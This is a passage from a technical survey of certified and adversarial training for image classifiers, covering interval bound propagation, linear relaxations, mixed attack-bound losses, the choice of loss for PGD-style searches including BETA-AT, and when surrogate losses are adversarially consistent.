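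### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives every unit in the network an interval that contains all the values the unit can take. With a max-norm budget, it works as follows, where $\mu$ holds the centres of the intervals and $r$ their radii:

1. At the input, set $\mu = x$ and $r = \epsilon$ for every pixel value.
2. At a linear or convolutional layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$, compute $\mu' = W\mu + b$ and $r' = |W|\,r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights.
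3. At a ReLU layer, apply the ReLU to both ends of each interval.
4. At the last layer, subtract the scores inside the weight matrix, so that the output is a lower bound $\underline{m}_k$ on the margin over each wrong class $k$.
5. Insert these bounds into the cross-entropy, $\ell_{\text{ver}} = \log\big(1 + \sum_{k\neq y} e^{-\underline{m}_k}\big)$.

Cross-entropy rises whenever a margin falls, so $\ell_{\text{ver}}$ is at least as high as the worst-case loss. In the first layer, each radius is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the unit's weights. This is the dual-norm formula from the linear case, and it is exact for each unit taken alone. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) puts the computation needed for the bounds at two to four evaluations of the network.

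A small example shows where the bound becomes loose. Suppose the adversary can move a single input $x$ between −0.5 and 0.5. The hidden units are $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+2)$, and the margin is $h_2 - h_1$. Both ReLU inputs are positive over this range, so the margin is $(x+2)-(x+1) = 1$ for every $x$, and the logistic loss is 0.313.

IBP bounds $h_1$ within $[0.5, 1.5]$ and $h_2$ within $[1.5, 2.5]$. It then subtracts the highest $h_1$ from the lowest $h_2$, which gives a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.693. But $h_2$ is lowest at $x=-0.5$ and $h_1$ is highest at $x=0.5$, so no single input produces both values. The ReLUs introduce no error here, so the bound exceeds the true worst-case loss only because IBP treats the two units as independent.

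This error compounds from layer to layer, and on an ordinary network the bound is usually too loose to prove anything. IBP works in training because the weights adjust to make the bound tighter, as *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* showed. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) measured the effect by counting the ReLUs that can switch on or off within the perturbation budget. In a CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP at a budget of 2/255, random sampling found that at least 0.97% of the ReLUs can switch, and the interval bounds showed that at most 1.26% can.

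Training has to approach this state gradually. De Palma and colleagues raised the budget from zero to its full value over 80 epochs in most of their CIFAR-10 runs. A weak $\ell_1$ penalty can also help, presumably because the radii grow with the absolute values of the weights. In Mao and colleagues' experiments at 2/255, a coefficient of $10^{-6}$ raised the certified accuracy of IBP training from 55.45% to 55.99%, but a coefficient of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ lowered it to 54.11%.

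### Linear relaxations

A linear relaxation accounts for how the units depend on each other. It bounds each unit above and below by linear functions of the previous layer, substitutes these bounds backwards until only the input remains, and only then computes a numerical bound. In the example, the two occurrences of $x$ cancel and the bound is exactly 1.

Approximation enters when a ReLU can switch. If its input $z$ ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, the usual upper bound is the straight line that meets the ReLU at both ends of the range:

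$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l).$$

If $x$ now ranges from −1.5 to 1.5, the input of $h_1$ lies between −0.5 and 2.5, so $h_1 \le \frac{5}{6}(x+1.5)$ and the margin is at least $x/6 + 0.75$. The minimum of this bound is 0.5, at $x=-1.5$, which is again the true worst case. IBP gives a lower bound of −2 on the margin, and so a loss of 2.13 instead of 0.47. In larger networks, linear relaxations are rarely exact, because the line lies above the ReLU everywhere between the two ends.

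### Why tighter bounds can train worse models

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a tighter bound makes a better training loss, as one would expect. It compared five relaxations, each used for both training and certification. Tightness was measured by how many inputs each relaxation could certify on the same ordinarily trained network as the perturbation budget grew. The MNIST results are for $\epsilon = 0.3$ and the CIFAR-10 results are for $\epsilon = 8/255$.

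| Relaxation | Tightness (higher is tighter) | Certified, MNIST | Certified, CIFAR-10 | Continuous | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% | yes | yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% | no | yes |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% | no | no |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% | yes | no |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory | no | no |

The loosest relaxation, IBP, did best on both datasets. At least for hBox, the worse results must come from the optimisation. hBox uses intervals only for ReLUs that can switch, and its bounds are always at least as tight as IBP's, so with a perfect optimiser it could not certify fewer inputs.

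The first of Jovanović and colleagues' two explanations is that some bounds jump as the weights change. For example, CROWN uses one of two lower bounds for a switching ReLU: 0 if $-l \ge u$, and $z$ otherwise. Suppose the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)+1$, where $x$ is between −1 and 1 and $w$ is a trainable parameter near zero. The true minimum is 1. CROWN also gives 1 when $w \le 0$, but as soon as $w$ is positive it uses the other lower bound, and the result drops to $w$, which is close to 0, without the gradient reflecting the jump.

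The other explanation is sensitivity, or how the bounds change with the weights. If the first-layer weights move by $\delta$ along the gradient, IBP's output bounds change piecewise linearly. In DeepZ and CROWN, the slope $u/(u-l)$ depends on the weights, so the bounds become ratios of polynomials in $\delta$. For three linear layers of 100 units each, the degree of these polynomials can be up to 60,000, though it may be lower. Such a loss can have many local optima in which gradient descent gets stuck.

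A controlled experiment on MNIST supports the first explanation. Jovanović and colleagues artificially loosened IBP and varied how often the bound jumped, while keeping its tightness roughly constant. With moderate slack, certified accuracy fell from 81.8% to 57.0% when the jumps became a thousand times as frequent, but with very little slack the frequency made no difference. Jumps can therefore badly harm training, although this doesn't show that they account for most of CROWN's shortfall. Modifying individual relaxations to fix one property often made another worse, and none of the modified versions beat IBP.

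*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) proposes smoothing the loss so that gradient descent can use tight relaxations. The full CROWN-IBP method, a hybrid that moves from linear bounds to intervals during training, often outperforms pure IBP. Still, Mao and colleagues describe intervals as the most effective approximation for training.

### Mixing an attack with a bound

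The search underestimates the worst-case loss and IBP overestimates it, so later methods combine the two. A mixing coefficient $\tau$ between 0 and 1 sets the weight given to each.

*Certified Training* (2022) introduced SABR, which runs PGD and then propagates intervals from a small box of radius $\tau\epsilon$ around the point PGD found. SABR shifts the box inwards if it would extend beyond the budget. Propagating a smaller box accumulates less error and constrains the weights less.

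De Palma and colleagues showed that simple weighted averages work as well. MTL-IBP averages the two losses,

$$\ell_{\text{MTL}} = (1-\tau)\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\hat\delta),y) + \tau\,\ell_{\text{ver}},$$

and CC-IBP averages the margins before computing the loss,

$$m_k^{\text{CC}} = (1-\tau)\,m_k(x+\hat\delta) + \tau\,\underline{m}_k.$$

All three methods reduce to adversarial training at $\tau=0$ and to IBP at $\tau=1$. In the first example, with $\tau = 0.2$, SABR's box has a radius of 0.1 and its margin bound is 0.8, which gives a loss of 0.371. CC-IBP gives the same loss, and MTL-IBP gives 0.389. All three are much closer to the true worst-case loss of 0.313 than IBP's 0.693 is. In general, however, a mixed loss can be above or below the worst-case loss, so a low training loss no longer proves robustness, and a verifier has to prove it after training.

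The $\tau$ that brings the training loss closest to the worst-case loss does not necessarily give the lowest sum of clean and verified loss. De Palma and colleagues found this on held-out CIFAR-10 images, using a computationally intensive verifier to bound the worst-case loss more tightly. Overestimates worked better at 2/255 and underestimates at 8/255, so $\tau$ needs to be tuned on the accuracies themselves.

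### How the coefficient shifts accuracy

Mao and colleagues retuned the main methods in a single codebase, using the same seven-layer convolutional network for each. They certified the test images with a complete verifier, which splits switching ReLUs into their "on" and "off" cases and bounds each case separately. It can settle every input if it has enough time, but they stopped it after 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in per cent.

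| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Under attack, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Under attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67 | about 0 | 72.41 | 78.71 | about 0 | 35.93 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 67.69 | 54.28 | 35.41 | 36.02 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 65.56 | 52.71 | 35.34 | 36.11 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.11 | 57.28 | 48.25 | 32.59 | 32.77 |
| IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 56.10 | 48.51 | 35.28 | 35.48 |

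For the PGD models, the verifier ran out of time on each of the first ten images and Mao and colleagues stopped there, so the zeros do not mean that these models are vulnerable. For the other models, the true worst-case accuracy on the test images lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, which often differ by only a fraction of a point.

The rows for PGD, MTL-IBP and IBP also show the effect of the coefficient, although other settings differ. At 2/255, MTL-IBP with $\tau = 0.01$ has 11 points more clean accuracy and 8 points more certified accuracy than IBP, which has $\tau = 1$. PGD, with $\tau = 0$, gains another 10 points of clean accuracy but loses the proofs. Lowering $\tau$ thus improves both accuracies at first, but beyond some point it raises clean accuracy and lowers certified accuracy.

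At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the best coefficient is about 0.5, and the gain over IBP is almost entirely in clean accuracy. Larger budgets leave more ReLUs that can switch between active and inactive, which makes verification harder and favours a stronger constraint.

### Results from 2026

Much of the apparent improvement from one method to the next came from uneven tuning. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, gave each method 300 training runs per benchmark and looked for the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy instead of a single best model.

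On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR reached 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, while MTL-IBP reached 79.87% and 64.54%. On Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255, one MTL-IBP model reached 39.75% clean and 30.67% certified accuracy, 3.8 and 2.9 points more than in the earlier benchmark. SABR could reach a higher clean accuracy there, 42.10%, but its certified accuracy was then lower, at 27.42%.

At 8/255, there was hardly any progress in certified accuracy. Plain IBP reached 35.35% and MTL-IBP 35.27%, although MTL-IBP's clean accuracy was three points higher. The limit is partly due to architecture. De Palma and colleagues list an older result in which SortNet, a network designed for max-norm robustness, reached 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy.

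These figures are somewhat optimistic because Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test set, as is usual in the field. When they tuned on a fifth of the training images instead, the CIFAR-10 results were almost always worse on both measures.

Another approach uses distillation, in which one network learns from another. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports the highest certified accuracy among ReLU networks in every setting it tests, but CC-DIST, another distillation method, generally keeps more clean accuracy.

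Verification has itself become a bottleneck. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark built from six MTL-IBP networks. A leading verifier failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 cases within 1,000 seconds each, spending nearly 35 days of computing time on them. A shorter limit is usually enough for comparing models. Kaulen and colleagues cut it to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10, which reduced the total computing time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 to 208 hours and left the set of best models unchanged.

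### When a bound is worth its cost

Training on an upper bound is worth considering when someone needs a proof of robustness and the perturbation budget is small and measured in the maximum norm. At 2/255, it lowers clean accuracy by about ten points compared with PGD training. On Tiny-ImageNet, the retuned MTL-IBP model's certified accuracy is only 2.5 points below what Mao and colleagues' PGD model achieves under attack, though its clean accuracy is seven points lower. MTL-IBP and SABR are the methods to try first, with $\tau$ tuned on held-out images.

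For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a search is the better choice unless you need a proof. In the table, the certified models match PGD's accuracy under attack, but that PGD result is weak. Pan and Yao's larger network, trained using PGD with weight averaging, had 82.36% clean accuracy and 50.49% under AutoAttack. The MTL-IBP model would be more robust than this network only if AutoAttack missed errors on more than 14% of the test images.

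If the system must check every new input as it runs, a fast proof matters more than a final percentage point of certified accuracy. For De Palma and colleagues' MTL-IBP model at 8/255, intervals alone certified 34.61% of test images, compared with 35.44% for the complete verifier. The interval check needs only a few network evaluations and can flag inputs whose prediction it cannot prove stable.

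Interval methods are of little use for Euclidean budgets. A ball of radius 1 around an image contains points where any single pixel differs by 1, so the smallest box around the ball covers the whole pixel range. Mao and colleagues know of no deterministic certified training method for the Euclidean norm that scales to networks of the size they used.

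## Choosing the loss that the search maximises

The weight update needs a loss that changes smoothly with the weights, and cross-entropy works well for this. The search, however, has to find an allowed perturbation that makes the model err, so it can maximise any function of the scores that leads to such a perturbation. Gowal and colleagues note that most work nevertheless uses the same loss for both.

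### The candidates

Let $z_k$ be the score of class $k$ at the perturbed input, $p_k$ the corresponding probability and $C$ the number of classes.

| Search loss | Formula | Direction of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $\log\big(1+\sum_{k\ne y} e^{z_k-z_y}\big)$ | all wrong classes, weighted by probability |
| Margin loss | $\max_{k\ne y} z_k - z_y$ | the wrong class that currently scores highest |
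| Targeted margin | $z_t - z_y$ | one chosen wrong class $t$ |
| Divergence | $\sum_k p_k \log(p_k/p_k^{\text{clean}})$ | any change from the clean prediction |

The margin loss is the margin with its sign reversed. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) shows that it is negative for correct predictions and zero or positive for errors. The difference-of-logits-ratio loss, which Gowal and colleagues use in their evaluation, divides the margin loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves this ratio unchanged, so scaling up a network's scores does not weaken the search.

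Cross-entropy blends the targeted margins, as its gradient shows:

$$\nabla_\delta(-\log p_y) = \sum_{k\ne y} p_k\,\nabla_\delta(z_k - z_y).$$

The search moves towards all the wrong classes at once. If two of them lie in opposite directions, their contributions can cancel.

TRADES, a training loss that penalises changes in the prediction, searches with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which does not depend on the label. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 on the clean image. Raising this to 0.9 gives a divergence of 0.226, while lowering it to 0.45, which makes the prediction wrong, gives only 0.046. A search that could reach both points would select the first, where the prediction is still correct and more confident. The divergence also has zero gradient at the clean image, so the search has to start from another point.

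### Where cross-entropy prefers a harmless point

Robey and colleagues argue that cross-entropy can also lead the search away from errors. Take ten classes, with the first one correct, and suppose the budget contains two points with these probabilities:

- At point A, the correct class has 0.11, one wrong class has 0.09 and the other eight have 0.10 each. The prediction is correct, and the cross-entropy is $-\log 0.11 = 2.21$.
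- At point B, the correct class has 0.49, one wrong class has 0.51 and the rest have 0. The prediction is wrong, and the cross-entropy is $-\log 0.49 = 0.71$.

A search that maximises cross-entropy returns A and misses the error at B. The loss at a point like A grows as $\log C$ with the number of classes $C$, while the loss at B stays the same.

If the cross-entropy loss is below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the prediction is correct, because the correct class has more than half the probability. If the loss is above $\log C$, where $C$ is the number of classes, the prediction is wrong, because the correct class has less than an even share and some other class must have more. Between these values, the loss doesn't determine whether the prediction is correct, because the remaining probability could be spread thinly over the other classes or concentrated on one that exceeds the correct class. This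 range runs from 0.69 to 2.30 with ten classes and from 0.69 to 6.91 with a thousand.

With two classes, the range disappears. Cross-entropy is then $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin, so the highest loss and the lowest margin occur at the same point. In general,

$$\log(1+e^{-m}) \;\le\; -\log p_y \;\le\; \log\big(1+(C-1)e^{-m}\big).$$

An exact search on cross-entropy therefore ends at a point whose margin is at most $\log(C-1)$ above the lowest margin in the budget, which is 2.2 for ten classes. With ten classes, if the budget contains a point where a wrong class is more than nine times as probable as the correct one, the search always ends at an error. It can miss only when every error in the budget is narrower than that, like B.

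Whether one budget ever contains two such points depends on the network. Robey and colleagues show that it can happen even for a linear model, with two inputs and the scores

$$z_1 = -x_2, \qquad z_2 = -x_1, \qquad z_3 = x_1.$$

The input is $(0,-1)$, the correct class is 1 and the Euclidean budget is 0.8. The clean scores are $(1, 0, 0)$. Moving left along $x_1$ raises the score of class 2, and moving right raises the score of class 3. Their contributions to the cross-entropy gradient cancel along $x_1$, so the search moves straight up along $x_2$.

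| Search loss | Perturbation | Scores | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (0, 0.8) | (0.20, 0, 0) | 0.970 | correct |
| Targeted margin, class 3 | (0.57, 0.57) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | 0.920 | wrong |

The first row is the exact maximum of the cross-entropy, so more steps or restarts would not help. The example is a useful second unit test for attack code, because a bug that replaces the targeted margin with cross-entropy changes the outcome from an error to a correct prediction.

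### Attacking one class at a time

Switching to the margin loss removes the mismatch, but the search may still target a wrong class that cannot overtake the correct one within the budget, because the highest-scoring wrong class depends on where the search starts. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a single input value and three classes. To the right of the clean input, one wrong class gains on the correct class but cannot overtake it within the budget. To the left, the other wrong class can overtake it. A search that starts on the right ends at the right edge of the allowed range, where the classifier is still correct. One random start therefore succeeds half the time, and two succeed 75% of the time.

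Their attack, MultiTargeted, runs a separate search for each wrong class. In this example, two searches, one per class, always succeed. They prove that for a linear model and a convex set of perturbations, the attack always finds the optimum once it has targeted every wrong class. This is because each targeted margin is linear, so it has no local maxima other than the global one, whereas the maximum of several linear functions can have a local maximum at each edge of the budget.

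They also tested a million random linear classifiers with three classes. Where an error existed, ordinary PGD with two restarts found it in 96.16% of cases. The rate fell to 92.39% when only one of the wrong classes could outscore the correct class. Ordinary PGD is thus most likely to miss errors in models that have few ways to go wrong, which are the models that adversarial training is supposed to produce.

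The proof does not extend to deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues constructed examples in which ordinary PGD does better. They also found smaller differences on trained models than the theory might suggest. Cross-entropy and the margin loss usually worked about equally well in an attack. On the public MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, MultiTargeted reduced accuracy to 88.36%, but carefully tuned ordinary PGD reduced it to 88.21%.

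Robey and colleagues brought the per-class search into training. Their attack is BETA, short for Best Targeted Attack, and the training method is BETA-AT:

```
for each (x, y) in the batch:
    for each wrong class t:
        delta_t = result of a K-step search that
                  maximises z_t - z_y within the budget
    delta = the delta_t with the largest z_t - z_y

update theta with the average cross-entropy at x + delta
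```

The search and the update therefore use different losses, which is why Robey and colleagues describe the method as a non-zero-sum game. They prove that if the largest targeted margin is positive, the perturbation that attains it causes an error, and if it is negative, no allowed perturbation does. Unlike replacing the error count with cross-entropy, this reformulation is exact. But the proof assumes that every search reaches its true maximum, and in a network each search can fail to do so.

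They also describe a smoothed version that trains on all the perturbations, weighting each by an exponential of its margin. Two wrong classes with almost the same margin then influence the update almost equally, instead of a tiny difference deciding which one is used.

When BETA was used to attack nine leading CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, 30 steps gave accuracies that differed from AutoAttack's by 0.03 to 0.17 points, and the attack ran about five times as fast. This efficiency comes mainly from the targeted loss, since the targeted version of Auto-PGD, also with 30 steps, was at least as strong as BETA on all nine models.

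### BETA in training

The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in per cent. "Best" is the checkpoint that early stopping selected on held-out images, and "last" is the checkpoint at the end of training. The two columns on the right give the lowest accuracy under any of five attacks: FGSM, PGD with 10 and 40 steps, BETA with 10 steps, and Auto-PGD (APGD). The number after each method is its number of search steps.

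| Training | Clean, best | APGD, best | APGD, last | Lowest, best | Lowest, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 83.71 | 44.36 | 42.62 | 43.64 | 39.45 |
| TRADES-10 | 81.64 | 43.34 | 41.33 | 43.34 | 40.97 |
| MART-10 | 78.80 | 45.00 | 42.90 | 44.81 | 41.12 |
| BETA-AT-5 | 87.02 | 41.44 | 41.02 | 41.44 | 41.02 |
| BETA-AT-10 | 85.37 | 44.32 | 44.12 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA-AT-20 | 82.11 | 45.27 | 45.25 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

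At the best checkpoint, BETA-AT-10 and PGD-10 have almost the same accuracy under APGD, at 44.32% and 44.36%. BETA-AT-10's clean accuracy is 1.7 points higher, which is close to the variation between runs that Gowal and colleagues measured for a larger network.

The difference appears at the end of training, when the PGD-10 model's accuracy under APGD falls to 42.62% while BETA-AT-10's stays at 44.12%. APGD understates the PGD-10 model's fall, because forty steps of plain PGD reduced the last checkpoint's accuracy further, to 39.45%. It is unusual for APGD to be the weaker attack.

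Robey and colleagues conclude that their formulation eliminates robust overfitting and that the usual surrogate loss causes it. Training was stable in these runs, but the reason is less certain. BETA-AT-10 runs nine searches per image and PGD-10 runs one, so the two differ in the amount of searching as well as in the loss. PGD training with nine restarts per image would be the right control. Early stopping also removes nearly all of the advantage and requires only a few extra evaluations.

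#### The cost of a search per class

With $C$ classes and $K$ steps, each update takes $(C-1)K + 1$ pairs of forward and backward passes. The searches cannot share these passes because their perturbations differ after the first step.

| Method | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| BETA-AT-10 | 91 | 991 | 9,991 |

BETA-AT-10 takes about eight times as much computation as PGD-10 on CIFAR-10, and about 90 times as much on CIFAR-100. Even BETA-AT-5 takes four times as much, and its best checkpoint is less robust than PGD-10's.

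Gowal and colleagues suggest restricting MultiTargeted to the wrong classes with the highest scores. Doing the same in BETA-AT-10 with three target classes would bring it down to 31 passes, however many classes the dataset has. The easiest class to reach may not be among the three, so the restricted search needs checking against the full one on a sample of images.

Weight averaging improves robustness with less compute. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 benchmark, it raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training by about six points. That gain is far larger than any difference between PGD and BETA-AT at the best checkpoint, although the training protocols differ.

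### Does the usual objective void all guarantees?

Robey and colleagues say that replacing the error count with a surrogate in the min-max objective "voids all guarantees" on robustness. This claim holds for the perturbation that the search returns. As the linear example shows, even a search that finds the exact maximum of the cross-entropy can return a correctly classified point when another point within the budget is misclassified.

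The maximum loss, divided by $\log 2$, is still an upper bound on the worst-case error, as in the first section. If the exact worst-case loss of an image is below $\log 2$, no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) proves the same inequality for two classes and a general loss $\varphi(m)$ of the margin, with $\varphi(0)$ in place of $\log 2$.

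BETA's advantage is a tighter bound. Let $\delta_m$ be the perturbation with the lowest margin. If an error exists anywhere in the budget, there is one at $\delta_m$, and therefore

$$\mathbf{1}\{\text{an error exists}\} \;\le\; \frac{\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta_m),y)}{\log 2} \;\le\; \frac{\max_\delta \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)}{\log 2}.$$

BETA-AT minimises the middle term, and the right-hand term is the usual objective. With points A and B as the only candidates, the middle term is 1.03 and the right-hand term is 3.18. Minimising the usual objective therefore means lowering the loss at points like A, where the model is correct but unsure. That may be inefficient, but a model is provably robust if its exact worst-case loss is low enough.

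Both bounds require exact maxima, which a real search does not guarantee, whichever loss it uses.

### Margin loss in training

In their 2020 study of adversarial training, Gowal and colleagues trained the 28-layer network from the first section with each combination of two update losses and three search losses. They compared accuracy under 40 steps of PGD on the margin loss with accuracy under a stronger set of attacks that included MultiTargeted. The results are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in per cent.

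| Update loss | Search loss | Clean | PGD-40, margin | Stronger attacks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | cross-entropy | 84.85 | 53.87 | 50.80 | 3.07 |
| Cross-entropy | divergence | 88.21 | 50.67 | 48.53 | 2.14 |
| Cross-entropy | margin loss | 85.12 | 54.72 | 48.79 | 5.93 |
| TRADES | cross-entropy | 83.01 | 54.19 | 52.76 | 1.43 |
| TRADES | divergence | 82.74 | 53.85 | 51.91 | 1.94 |
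| TRADES | margin loss | 81.60 | 54.47 | 51.28 | 3.19 |

Under the weaker attack, the margin loss looks best for both update losses. Under the stronger attacks, it is two points behind cross-entropy with the ordinary update and 1.5 points behind with TRADES. Gowal and colleagues take the large drops in accuracy from the weaker attack to the stronger ones as a sign of gradient masking. With 500,000 additional images and the ordinary update, the drop was even larger, at 6.35 points when the search maximised the margin loss, compared with 3.05 when it maximised cross-entropy.

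When the update uses cross-entropy, searching with the divergence gives the highest clean accuracy and the lowest robust accuracy. This fits the earlier two-class example, since a search that ignores the label makes some changes that do not make the prediction worse. The mismatch between the search loss and the update loss matters less in TRADES because the update penalises the same divergence. In TRADES, cross-entropy was the best search loss by 0.85 points without the additional images, and the divergence was the best by 0.47 points with them.

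#### Why BETA-AT might avoid the problem

These results can be reconciled with those of BETA-AT, which also searches on margins, because Gowal and colleagues trained with the untargeted margin loss, in a single search that follows whichever wrong class scores highest at each step. A network can learn to defeat such a search by giving a harmless class the highest score among the wrong classes near the clean image, as in the one-dimensional example. Running a separate search for each class, as in BETA-AT, prevents this because the lower-scoring classes are searched too. Cross-entropy partly prevents it, since every wrong class contributes to the gradient.

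This explanation is plausible, but the BETA-AT results only partly support it. For the best BETA-AT-10 checkpoint, accuracy was 0.9 points lower under the strongest of the five attacks than under 40-step PGD. The drop was 3.9 points for BETA-AT-20, from 49.20% to 45.27%, and 2.3 points for PGD-10. Some gradient masking may therefore remain with the longer search. The two studies used different attacks and networks, so their drops are not directly comparable.

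For training, cross-entropy remains the sensible default for the search, because it needs only one search per image and has the better record under strong attacks. The untargeted margin loss is best avoided. Targeted margins are most useful in the periodic check of the search's shortfall, which uses only a few hundred images, so attacking every class takes less computation than it would in training. That check should count the errors the attacks find rather than measure cross-entropy, which can be lower at a misclassified point than at a correctly classified one.

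### Does minimising the surrogate minimise the error?

Even if every search is exact, updating the weights to minimise the worst-case surrogate loss may not minimise the worst-case error rate. The upper bound does not guarantee that it will when some error is unavoidable. For example, if the lowest attainable surrogate loss is 0.6, the bound only limits the error rate to at most 87%.

A loss for which the answer is yes on every data distribution is adversarially consistent. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, found out exactly which losses have this property in the case of two classes. They consider losses $\varphi(m)$ that are continuous and nonnegative, never increase with the margin and approach zero for large margins. Such a loss is adversarially consistent if and only if

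$$\inf_{\alpha}\; \frac{\varphi(\alpha)+\varphi(-\alpha)}{2} \;<\; \varphi(0).$$

The left side is the lowest average loss on an input whose two labels are equally likely, and the right side is the loss for a score of zero. The average loss on such an input must therefore be lower for some score that favours one label than for a score of zero.

No convex loss can meet this condition, because convexity makes the average of $\varphi(\alpha)$ and $\varphi(-\alpha)$ at least $\varphi(0)$. The $\rho$-margin loss, $\varphi_\rho(m) = \min(1, \max(1 - m/\rho, 0))$, does meet it. This loss equals 1 for any error, falls linearly to 0 at $m = \rho$ and stays there.

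| Loss | $\varphi(0)$ | Lowest average | Adversarially consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (cross-entropy) | 0.693 | 0.693 | no |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | no |
| Exponential | 1 | 1 | no |
| Sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{m})$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| Shifted sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{m-1})$ | 0.731 | 0.5 | yes |
| $\rho$-margin | 1 | 0.5 | yes |

The sigmoid fails although it is not convex. Shifting it to the right by any positive amount makes it pass.

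#### A counterexample with one input

The failure is easiest to see with a single input $x_0$ that is labelled $+1$ half the time and $-1$ half the time, a simplified version of an example that Frank and Niles-Weed adapted from earlier work. No classifier can have a worst-case error rate below 50%, and a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere has a rate of exactly 50%.

Now take the function $f_n$ that equals $1/n$ at $x_0$ and $-1/n$ everywhere else, and let it predict $+1$ when its value is positive.

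1. If the label is $+1$, the adversary moves the input slightly, the score becomes $-1/n$ and the prediction is wrong.
2. If the label is $-1$, the adversary leaves the input where it is, the score is $1/n$ and the prediction is wrong again.
3. The worst-case margin is $-1/n$ in both cases, so the worst-case loss is $\varphi(-1/n)$.

The worst-case error rate is 100% for every $n$. But the worst-case logistic loss is 0.744 for $n=10$, 0.698 for $n=100$ and 0.694 for $n=1000$, and it approaches the minimum of 0.693 as $n$ grows. Training can therefore get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss while the error rate is twice what it should be.

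A continuous function that passes from $1/n$ to $-1/n$ within the budget gives the same losses and errors, so the jump at $x_0$ is not essential. Under the $\rho$-margin loss, all these functions have a loss of 1. A constant score of $\rho$ has a loss of 0.5, so minimising the loss rules these functions out.

Few photographs are equally likely to have either of two labels, but an adversary can create inputs that are. Suppose two equally common images with opposite labels are less than $2\epsilon$ apart. The adversary can move both to their midpoint, where each label is then equally likely.

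#### Why the standard theory does not carry over

Without an adversary, the logistic, hinge and exponential losses are all consistent. Proofs usually show that the loss is calibrated, which means that, at each input considered separately, scores whose expected surrogate loss approaches its minimum also have an expected error that approaches its minimum. This is enough because calibration and consistency are equivalent in the standard setting. Under attack, the loss at an input depends on the scores at all the points around it, so checking each input separately is no longer enough to prove consistency.

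In the counterexample, the function that is zero everywhere minimises both the surrogate loss and the error rate. But the functions in the sequence that approaches it have a higher error rate, because their tiny scores have different signs at neighbouring points. Consistent losses prevent this by keeping the best scores away from zero. For the $\rho$-margin loss, the best score at any input has an absolute value of at least $\rho$.

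BETA does not solve this problem. With two classes, its search finds the same worst point as a search on cross-entropy, and its update uses the same convex loss, so the two objectives are identical and the counterexample applies to both.

### When convex losses still work

The counterexample shows that convex losses fail on some distributions, but there are important exceptions. Frank's 2025 paper derives risk bounds from these exceptions, which limit how far the worst-case error rate can exceed its minimum. Let $R(f)$ be the worst-case error rate and $R_\varphi(f)$ the expected worst-case surrogate loss, and let $R^*$ and $R_\varphi^*$ be the lowest values any function can attain.

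#### Well-separated classes

If the two classes are at least $2\epsilon$ apart, a perfectly robust classifier exists and both minima are zero. (When they are exactly $2\epsilon$ apart, the result also needs the data to have a density.) Then

$$R(f) \;\le\; \frac{R_\varphi(f)}{\varphi(0)}$$

for any loss of the kind above with $\varphi(0) > 0$. For data like this, driving cross-entropy to zero is enough.

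#### Labels that stay clear under attack

Suppose that some error is unavoidable, but that after an optimal attack one of the labels still has a probability of at least $\frac{1}{2}+a$ at every point. Frank proves that

$$R(f)-R^* \;\le\; \frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{R_\varphi(f)-R_\varphi^*}{\varphi(0)-C_\varphi^*(\tfrac12-a)},$$

where $C_\varphi^*(\eta)$ is the lowest expected loss at a point whose label is $+1$ with probability $\eta$. For the logistic loss, this is the entropy of the label, which makes the factor in front of the excess surrogate loss easy to calculate. It is 5.3 if the likelier label has a probability of at least 95%, 20 at 75% and about 520 at 55%. An excess surrogate loss of 0.01 therefore limits the excess error to 5, 20 and 520 percentage points, and the last of these limits says nothing.

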